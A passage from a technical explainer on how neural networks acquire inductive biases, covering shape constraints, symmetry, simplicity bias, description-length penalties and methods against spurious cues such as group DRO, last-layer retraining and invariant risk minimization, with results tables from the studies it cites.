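has a slope of 1.1 at every one of those points, so the penalty is zero. Halfway between them the slope is −0.9. The ripples never take the function more than 0.0016 away from the straight line 0.1x, so the ordinary training error would hardly reveal them.

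In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) fitted an increasing function to 100 noisy observations. They penalized negative slopes at 200 points and checked the slope at 10,000. With a network built from sine functions, which can produce rapid ripples, the penalty fell to zero while violations remained between the 200 points.

They also ran a smoother network from 100 random starts with each of several methods.

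| Method | Runs with no violation | Test points in violation | Average error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 24% | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.6% | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2.0% | 0.091 |
| Lagrangian plus penalty | 73 | 0.5% | 0.093 |
| Slack network | 100 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Increasing by construction | 100 | 0 | 0.085 |

The penalty removed nearly all the violations, and the remaining ones were tiny, with the worst downward slope averaging about 0.0003. That may be good enough for a forecast, but not for a safety certificate or option prices, where even a slight inconsistency can disrupt later calculations.

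Wiedemann and colleagues trace many of these remaining violations to what they call *constraint drift*. Once the function satisfies the rule at a point, the penalty's gradient there is zero, so fitting the data can push the slope below zero again before the penalty has any effect. A Lagrangian method has the same weakness because its penalty weight falls to zero where the rule holds. In a task with no data to fit, the penalty reached a valid solution within about 2,000 steps and the weights stopped changing.

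The remedy is to add a second network, the *slack network*, whose outputs cannot be negative. Training pulls the main function's slope towards the slack network's output, and generally keeps doing so after the violations have gone. The method combines a hard constraint on the slack network with a soft loss on the main network.

The network in the last row restricts the signs of its weights and uses activation functions that only increase, so its output can't decrease anywhere. It fitted the data best among the methods that never broke the rule. When the main network used sine functions, though, the slack method had the lower error, 0.071 compared with 0.081.

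Checking a constraint at sampled points becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. Wiedemann and colleagues required functions to be convex, or bowl-shaped, and drew 10,000 new check points at every step. With two inputs, the slack method succeeded in all five runs and the penalty in none, but with four or five inputs both methods failed in every run. A network that was convex by construction never violated the constraint but had a larger error on the data in every case.

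### Three ways to teach a symmetry

Symmetries are also rules about every possible input. A function f is *equivariant* under rotation if f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R and input x, so rotating the input rotates the output to match. The forces on a molecule's atoms are equivariant. The molecule's energy is *invariant*, meaning rotation doesn't change it.

Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show how easily an ordinary network breaks rotational symmetry. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero. This operation leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but if the vector is first rotated by 180° to (−1, −1), the result is (0, 0) rather than (−1, −1).

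An *equivariant layer* uses only operations that respect the symmetry. For each atom i, it might compute

Σⱼ φ(|rᵢⱼ|) rᵢⱼ,

where rᵢⱼ is the arrow from atom i to its neighbour j and φ is a learned function. A rotation turns the arrows without changing their lengths, so the sum turns with them, whatever φ training finds. Another exact method rotates each input into a standard pose, runs an ordinary network and rotates the answer back. Its weakness is that for a nearly symmetric object, such as a sphere with a tiny dent, a very small change can flip the standard pose.

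*Data augmentation* leaves the network unrestricted and trains it on rotated copies of the examples, with the answers rotated to match. A *soft symmetry penalty* adds a loss term that penalizes either errors on transformed copies or differences between the network's outputs on an example and its copy. Penalizing errors on the copies amounts to data augmentation with an adjustable weight.

How well augmentation works depends on the symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) estimates how many transformed copies a network would need. Mirroring a molecule through a point requires only one extra copy. Relabelling identical atoms requires far too many, since even ten atoms have 3.6 million orderings. Augmentation is manageable for rotation, and averaging predictions over several orientations can reduce the remaining error. The paper identifies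 no simple way to teach energy conservation by augmentation.

Learned symmetry rarely becomes exact. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a strict test, and mostly 1.000, while models that had to learn the symmetry scored near zero. Some models learned a reflection symmetry from large-scale pretraining that their architecture did not enforce, but others built the same way did not. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that image models of every class were less symmetric on new data than on their training data.

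### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, left built-in rotational and translational symmetry out of a leading model of proteins and other biological molecules, and found that the architecture was simpler without it and did not need it. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe a wider move away from built-in symmetry. Equivariant layers, which build in such symmetry, often run slowly on hardware designed for large matrix multiplications and can be hard to tune. AlphaFold 3 shows that a very successful model can do without them, but it does not show how well an equivariant version would have performed with the same amount of compute.

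Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) provide the more direct comparison in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecular structures. For each kind, the error fell roughly as C⁻ᵞ, where C is the amount of computation used in training.

| Network | Exponent γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
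|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| Equivariant, simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| Symmetric, distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Equivariant, detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

On these figures, the symmetric networks' advantage grows with scale. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of the number of operations, so equivariant layers kept their benefit despite being slower.

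The unrestricted network then received a soft symmetry penalty with five rotated copies per example. The exponent didn't change, but each step needed six times the computation, which implies an error nearly 30% higher at the same total compute budget (6 to the power 0.142 is 1.29). Rotated copies did help when data was scarce. With 1% of the data repeated 100 times, the unrestricted network overfitted without augmentation. Adding it restored the original exponent but did not close the growing gap to the best equivariant network.

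Much of the benefit seems to come from how richly a network represents geometry, because symmetry alone can't explain these results. The last three networks in the table all respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The simplest equivariant network did only slightly better than the unrestricted one. Giving the best network more detailed directional features improved its exponent further, although it was already symmetric. Equivariant layers are one way to make rich representations workable.

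Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also cite contrary evidence from Brehmer and colleagues (2025), who found that on a different task, unrestricted networks with augmentation matched equivariant ones given enough computation. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting. In some comparisons they cite, built-in symmetry led to faster improvement as data grew, while augmentation was more accurate on small datasets, contrary to the common view that built-in knowledge matters most when data is scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results are a good reason to keep geometric structure in networks that predict molecular forces, but they don't settle whether to do so for larger models or other tasks.

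### When the symmetry is only approximate

An exact layer cannot represent a real departure from symmetry. Suppose two mirror-image inputs have true outputs of 1.0 and 1.2. A network with exact mirror symmetry must give both the same answer, so its best answer is 1.1, however much data it has. If a penalty λ(y₁ − y₂)² is added to the squared errors instead, the network's two outputs can differ by 0.2/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.17 at λ = 0.1. Wilson's argument for soft preferences applies directly here, and forcing the symmetry would be a milder version of forcing a language model to follow wrong parse trees. But if the 0.2 difference were only measurement noise, the exact layer would be the right choice, because the penalty would preserve most of the noise.

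According to relativity, the laws governing a particle collision are the same for observers moving at different constant speeds. Recorded data break this *Lorentz symmetry* because detectors miss some particles and distort the measurements of others. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes a transformer trained to distinguish jets, or sprays of particles, produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. Its training loss included a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, equal to the squared difference between the outputs for a jet and for the same jet as a moving observer would see it.

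The study trained three networks of each kind on 200,000 jets, then replaced the W bosons with particles absent from training. The table shows the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen non-gluon jet above a gluon jet, so 0.5 is chance.

| Gluon jets against | No penalty | Symmetry penalty |
|---|---|---|
| W bosons (as in training) | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Z bosons (similar to W) | 0.936 | 0.943 |
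| Top quarks (very different) | 0.418 | 0.532 |

The penalty barely reduced performance on familiar jets. The gain on Z bosons was within the variation between runs. On top quarks, the penalty turned a ranking that was worse than chance into one slightly better than chance, so it weakened a misleading rule without producing a useful classifier. The study did not include a network with exact Lorentz symmetry, so it is unclear whether the soft version was the better choice.

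Building in a symmetry can also remove a shortcut. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a network that learns to draw samples from probability distributions. Building in symmetry under changes of scale made the network generalize better to modified problems but perform somewhat worse on the family it had trained on. The proposed explanation is that the network without this symmetry learned the typical scale of its training problems, which helped until the scale changed.

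All these methods need a mathematical statement of the rule. Conservation of energy is an equation relating a network's inputs and outputs, and a rotation is a known operation on coordinates. Even with such a statement, Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers only the constraints the designer wrote down, so it doesn't protect against a hazard the designer left out. Many intended rules have no known mathematical statement. For example, a designer who wants an image classifier to recognize an object by its shape has no equation that defines the shape in terms of pixels.

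## Images with one easy and one hard cue: tests of simplicity bias

Neural networks have a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple functions or easily extracted cues first, or exclusively. Researchers often cite this bias to explain why networks with far more weights than they need still do well on new data. It can also help a designer who can't write the intended rule as an equation, but only when that rule is simpler than the alternatives.

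In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one class the digit was 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. A 0 is easier to tell from a 1 than a car from a truck, but the networks could also learn to classify the photographs well. GoogLeNet, for example, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

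Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of the joined images. They then scrambled one half of each test image so that this half was unrelated to the label. The scores measure how well each network's outputs separated the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Images intact | Photograph scrambled | Digit scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
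| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Scrambling the photographs barely changed even the networks' confidence, so the networks had learned to ignore that half of the image. Two other choices of digits and objects gave the same result.

Shah and colleagues also built datasets from lists of numbers, where they could define simplicity exactly. The simplest cue was a number that was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut-off separated the classes. For each harder cue, the number's range was split into five or seven bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them required several cut-offs. Networks relied entirely on the simplest cue even when there were 249 harder ones.

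The networks relied on the simplest cue even when it was less reliable than the harder ones. In one dataset, a tenth of the simplest cue's values carried no information, so a rule based on that cue alone could be at most 95% accurate, while each of the harder cues predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on test data after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. With the simplest cue removed, the same networks reached about 100%.

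Neither weight decay nor dropout (switching off random units during training) made a difference, and neither did the choice among four common activation functions (the operations applied to each unit's input). Averaging several networks' predictions didn't help either, because the networks all relied on the same cue.

These datasets are artificial, partly because "feature" has no general definition for natural images, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The experiments show that simplicity bias can be extreme, but they don't show how often it is extreme in ordinary data.

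### Gradient starvation and a penalty on large outputs

One possible reason the networks ignored the photographs is that the gradient of the usual classification loss shrinks as the easy cue is learned. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's margin in favour of the right answer, and the size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + eᵐ). At m = 0, roughly where training begins, the gradient is 0.5. Once the easy cue has brought the margin to 4, it is about 0.018, or 28 times smaller. The weights that could respond to the photograph are trained through this same gradient, so they then learn very little.

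In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect. They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a linearized network with weight decay and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's output ŷ. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss for each example becomes

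log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) + (λ/2)ŷ².

Without the penalty, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but the penalty makes the loss lowest at the margin m where 1/(1 + eᵐ) = λm, about 1.6 for λ = 0.1. If the easy cue is stronger in some examples than in others, relying on it alone puts some margins above this target and others below it. Training can then reduce the loss by using other cues to make the margins more even.

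Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty, spectral decoupling, on coloured digits. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape could score at most 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

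The penalized network still used colour. When the test images contained colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. The ordinary network was completely confident in its colour-based answers, but the penalized one wasn't, so shape could outweigh colour in the penalized network when a digit was present. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test conditions, so the comparison overstates how well they work. They therefore present the result only as evidence that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

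They also trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training set. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty pulled the outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero and had four settings to tune.

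### Training many models to differ

Spectral decoupling failed on a harder version of the joined images in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021). Each image had four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four predicted the label in training, but networks trained with the penalty still used only the handwritten digit. That cue was probably so reliable that the network could bring nearly every example close to the target margin without the others.

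Teney and colleagues instead trained a collection of models together, with a penalty on pairs of models that respond to the same features. The *input gradient* of a model shows how its output would change if each input feature changed slightly. If gᵢ is the top score of model i and hᵏ contains the features of training example k, they minimized

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hᵏ) · ∇gⱼ(hᵏ),

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss of model i. In the earlier two-feature problem, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the input gradient (w₁, w₂). Two models that use only the shortcut both have the gradient (0, 1), so the dot product is 1. If one of them switches to the intended feature, its gradient becomes (1, 0) and the product falls to 0, with no loss of accuracy in training. The designer doesn't have to know which feature is the shortcut.

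To find out which blocks the models used, Teney and colleagues made four test sets, each with only one informative block. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
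| 8 models with the diversity penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the diversity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One model trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With 96 models, the collection came within 4 to 7 points of what this small network could achieve on each block. Most models were good at only one block.

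The gains on more natural images were smaller. One test was to recognize activities, such as climbing, in places unlike those in the training photographs. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it. Spectral decoupling scored 67.0%. On PACS, a test of whether networks can recognize objects in an unfamiliar visual style, the best model's average score rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

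All these figures rely on test results to pick the best model. In practice, the choice has to be made without them, and ordinary held-back examples can't show which cue a model uses. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples from the new conditions, or asking an expert to inspect which parts of the image each model uses. They stress that the activity photographs could equally well have been training data for recognizing places. The penalty makes the collection more likely to contain a model that uses the intended rule, but identifying that model still takes information from outside the training set.

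The number of models is also hard to set, because one model may mix intended and unintended cues if there are too few, and the intended rule may be split among several models if there are too many.

### Preferences that come from the architecture

Teney and colleagues (2021) wrote that varying the architecture had no effect on simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion. It examined the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights. For a network with two inputs, the outputs over a grid of points form a greyscale image. A simple function gives smooth shading, and a complex one gives fine, irregular patterns.

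Three measures of a function's complexity gave largely consistent results: how rapidly the function oscillates, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well a standard compression algorithm shrinks the list of its outputs.

| Favours simple functions | No effect | Favours complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
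| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual (skip) connections | | Multiplying internal signals, as attention does |

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks that used it computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested, but networks with sine, tanh or Gaussian activations computed more complex functions as their weights grew. This is because multiplying a ReLU's input by six only multiplies its output by six, whereas sin(6x), for example, oscillates six times as fast as sin(x).

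Because most weight settings in a ReLU network give simple functions, training tends to reach a simple one first. The network can still represent complex functions, so this is an architectural preference and not a hard constraint. Some such preference seems necessary, because a network that Teney and colleagues built with no bias towards any frequency was practically useless.

To test whether the preference carried over to trained networks, the researchers placed a band of colour beside each digit and made both cues predict a number. They then varied a constant that multiplied the input to each activation function. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, small constants led networks to rely on colour. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant and fell beyond it, so more complexity helped only up to that point.

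Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked when a preference other than simplicity would work better. They represented the activation function by its values at about 50 points and optimized them automatically. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the values to improve the network's results on validation data.

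The algorithm improved ordinary image classification only slightly. When it started from ReLU, it learned a function close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, networks with the learned activation functions performed about as well as the trees. On modular addition, the learned functions made networks generalize about ten times faster and essentially eliminated grokking, although some of these networks later overfitted.

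Teney and colleagues also retested images that joined a digit to a photograph, this time with ten classes. ReLU networks used only the digit. An activation function optimized for the photograph made the networks use the photograph more, but with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the digit again. Finding that function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and a designer who has such images can already tell the two rules apart.

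### Preferences that come from the initial weights

Training normally starts from random weights, but *meta-learning* can use many related tasks to find starting weights that let a network learn the next task quickly. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied it to 430 networks of four types: plain feed-forward networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

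In one task, networks saw objects labelled according to a hidden rule such as "red and not striped" and had to label others. After 200 training steps on ten labelled objects, starting from random weights, average accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or strings of bits. Starting from meta-learned weights and training for a single step, it ranged from 93.5% to 94.7%, and most of the difference between architectures disappeared.

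The architectures still differed somewhat on modular arithmetic, and all of them did badly on tasks very different from those used in meta-training. Meta-learned weights can provide an inductive bias that the architecture lacks, but that bias comes from the meta-training tasks, which the designer has to choose.

Starting weights had a weaker effect in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. They took networks that had already learned one of the harder cues perfectly, then continued training on data that also contained the simplest cue. The networks began to use the simplest cue as well. Mixing the learned weights equally with random ones was enough to make the networks rely only on the simplest cue again.

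### Small weights and short descriptions

A penalty for complexity needs a definition of complexity, and different definitions can favour different rules. Under both the L2 penalty, Σw², and the L1 penalty, Σ|w|, a network with smaller weights is simpler. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best network instead minimizes |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data using it. The second term is the usual prediction loss, so |H| acts as the penalty.

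In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which takes few bits, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes many more. L1 and L2 penalties favour 0.02234 because it is smaller, whereas a description-length penalty favours 0.1.

Abudy and colleagues compared the penalties on artificial languages with exact rules. One consists of strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. Recurrent networks had to predict the probability of each next symbol. For every language, the researchers started from a network that already did this perfectly, then ran a genetic search, which makes random changes and keeps the versions that score best. If a penalty favours the right grammar, the search should keep the perfect network or find one that is as good.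 The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the best possible value.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
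| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(A value can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite.)

With L1 and L2, the networks moved away from the exact rules to fit accidental patterns in the training strings. Even the L1 network that came within 0.2% on the first language assigned zero probability to a symbol the language allows. With the description-length penalty, the networks stayed at or near the correct grammar, though the one for the English fragment made a similar error. When the search could change the weights but not the network's structure, the largest gap was 0.8% for description length, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2.

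Weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, favoured the general method in modular addition, where that method needed smaller weights. But an exact rule for a language can have a short description without having small weights.

Starting from a perfect network tests whether a penalty favours the right solution but not whether training can find it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) found solutions for several such languages by minimizing description length, and proved that some of these solutions work for strings of any length. But the number of bits in a fraction doesn't change smoothly with its value, so gradient descent can't minimize this penalty directly. The genetic search used instead has succeeded only with small networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that suitable description-length objectives exist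 for transformers, but reports that optimizing them remains difficult.

### When the simplest rule isn't the intended one

Even a perfect measure of simplicity would select the intended rule only if that rule were the simplest one that fits. The intended rule was the simplest in the artificial languages but not in the joined images. Pezeshki and colleagues repeat a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can fit every example by learning chess or by following the arrows, and following the arrows is far simpler. Arguments that a preference for simplicity will make a model honest, or give it the intended goal, have the same problem.

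Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which rule a network will learn. With N training examples, the expected cost of a rule, apart from a constant, is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The following figures are invented to show how the cheapest rule changes with the amount of data.

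| Rule | L | D | Cost at N = 1,000 | Cost at N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Complex rule using every cue | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

In this example, the theory predicts that a network will learn the intended rule when it has between 4,500 and 40,000 training examples. With fewer, it should learn the simple shortcut, and with more, it should switch to the complex rule. The complex rule might rely on signs of where each training example came from and then fail on data from a new source, so extra data can make a network less reliable outside the training conditions. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the networks switched cues in the predicted order.

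By the same formula, more of the same data can't separate the shortcut from the intended rule if both predict the training labels equally well. They have the same D, so the one with the shorter description has the lower total at every N.

It is less clear how closely networks follow the theory when the shortcut predicts worse. In the dataset where a tenth of the simplest cue's values carried no information, each of those values left about one bit of the label unexplained. Switching to a perfect cue would have shortened the description of the labels by about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. A handful of cut-offs should take far fewer bits to describe, yet the networks didn't switch. The theory can accommodate this because L depends on the learner, and a rule that is short on paper may be hard for a particular network to learn. So a designer has to measure L for a particular network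 to predict what it will do.

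## Birds and their backgrounds: methods against spurious cues in image classifiers

A designer may know which cue a network should ignore even without an equation for what a duck looks like. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this situation in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, which is water for waterbirds and land for landbirds.

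| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right. A large network can follow this rule and memorize the 240 exceptions, which gives it the same training score as a network that has learned to recognize the birds.

Researchers tell the two solutions apart by calculating accuracy separately for each of the four groups and reporting the lowest figure, the *worst-group accuracy*. Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on one group. In Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, a network with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

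### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the largest of the four groups' losses. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted sum. It needs a background label for every training image, but not for new images.

If the network fits every training image, however, all four losses are close to zero, so the new objective has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by using weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, including results for blond hair in CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men.

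| | Waterbirds: ordinary loss | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ordinary loss | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA. Strong regularization made it help on both but made ordinary training worse. A network that can't memorize the exceptions must misclassify some images, and the average loss is lowest if those images belong to the smallest groups. Strong weight decay alone therefore favoured the shortcut on Waterbirds, where the ordinary network got only 36% of its worst group right in training, compared with 98% for group DRO with the same weight decay.

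Models also tend to generalize worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant to tune. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognize the birds, or it may recognize them but give the background more weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests which is true by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks with ordinary training.

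| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds well once the backgrounds were removed. Its internal features already contained the information needed to recognize the birds, but the last layer, which turns those features into an answer, relied too much on the background.

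Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, keeps the trained network except for its last layer, which they replace with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. In the earlier two-feature problem, this would mean keeping x₁ and x₂ but refitting w₁ and w₂ on data where x₂ no longer predicts the answer.

They took the balanced images from the validation set, which the first stage of training had not used. These were the results on Waterbirds in 2022, with each method's use of background labels:

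| Method | Use of background labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, to choose settings and fit the layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

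Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. A simpler method, the balanced subset, discards images until all four groups are the same size. The smallest group has 56 images, so this leaves 224 of the original 4,795.

The balanced subset helps separate the benefit of the labels from that of the method. Group DRO improved on ordinary training by 16.5 points, but using the same labels to discard images gained 14.2. On these figures, the worst-group objective itself added only about 2 points. This split is approximate because the results come from different studies with different tuning. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network scored 63.7%, while the ordinary network used as the baseline here scored 74.9%.

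Last-layer retraining can only use features that the network has already learned. The Waterbirds networks started with features learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that joined a digit to a second picture, as in demonstrations of simplicity bias. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer could recover the second cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone. It could recover much less when the digit always agreed with the label and the second cue was a photograph of a car or truck.

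Last-layer retraining has also had mixed results on medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the network susceptible to spurious cues. *SpurCon* (2026), which also starts from fixed image features, reported higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than last-layer retraining. It groups images by their label rather than by the spurious cue.

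### Invariant risk minimization

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need someone to identify the unwanted cue. *Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, needs only data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or countries, across which the cue's reliability varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. Unlike the link between grass and cows, the link between a cow's shape and its label is presumably the same in both countries.

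Their ideal version is a constraint. The network must compute features for which one final classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Checking this would require solving an optimization problem inside another, so they use a penalty instead. If f is the network's output and Rₑ is the loss in environment e, they minimize

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(∂Rₑ(w·f)/∂w)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

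The number w is a fixed classifier that only rescales the output. If making the output larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative in that environment is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits later used for spectral decoupling. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the digit's shape matches it in 75% of images in both. A rule based on shape should therefore assign its predictions a probability of 75% in both environments, and its penalty is zero. A rule based on colour should assign 80% in one and 90% in the other, so no single scale suits both.

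The penalty on the colour rule is small, however. At 85% confidence, which is best for the two environments combined, the derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares are 0.0075. The colour rule's ordinary loss is lower than the shape rule's by 0.14 per environment, so its total loss is still lower when λ is below about 19.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, colour reversed |
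|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty recovered most of the benefit of removing colour. It requires two environments that differ in the right way, whereas converting the images to grey requires knowing that colour is the shortcut.

### Why the penalty vanishes at zero training loss

The deliberately wrong labels made the coloured digits hard to fit perfectly with any simple rule. But large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and the penalty then stops working. With squared error, the derivative in each environment is the average of 2f(f − y), where y is the correct answer. If f equals y on every image, the derivative is zero, whether the network recognizes cows by shape, by grass or from a memorized list.

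With the usual classification loss, the derivative approaches zero but never reaches it. An image that the network classifies correctly by a margin m contributes m/(1 + eᵐ) to the derivative's size. At a margin of 10, that is 0.00045, or 0.0000002 after squaring. The IRM penalty therefore can't distinguish between training-equivalent solutions with zero loss, which are the ones a designer most wants it to distinguish.

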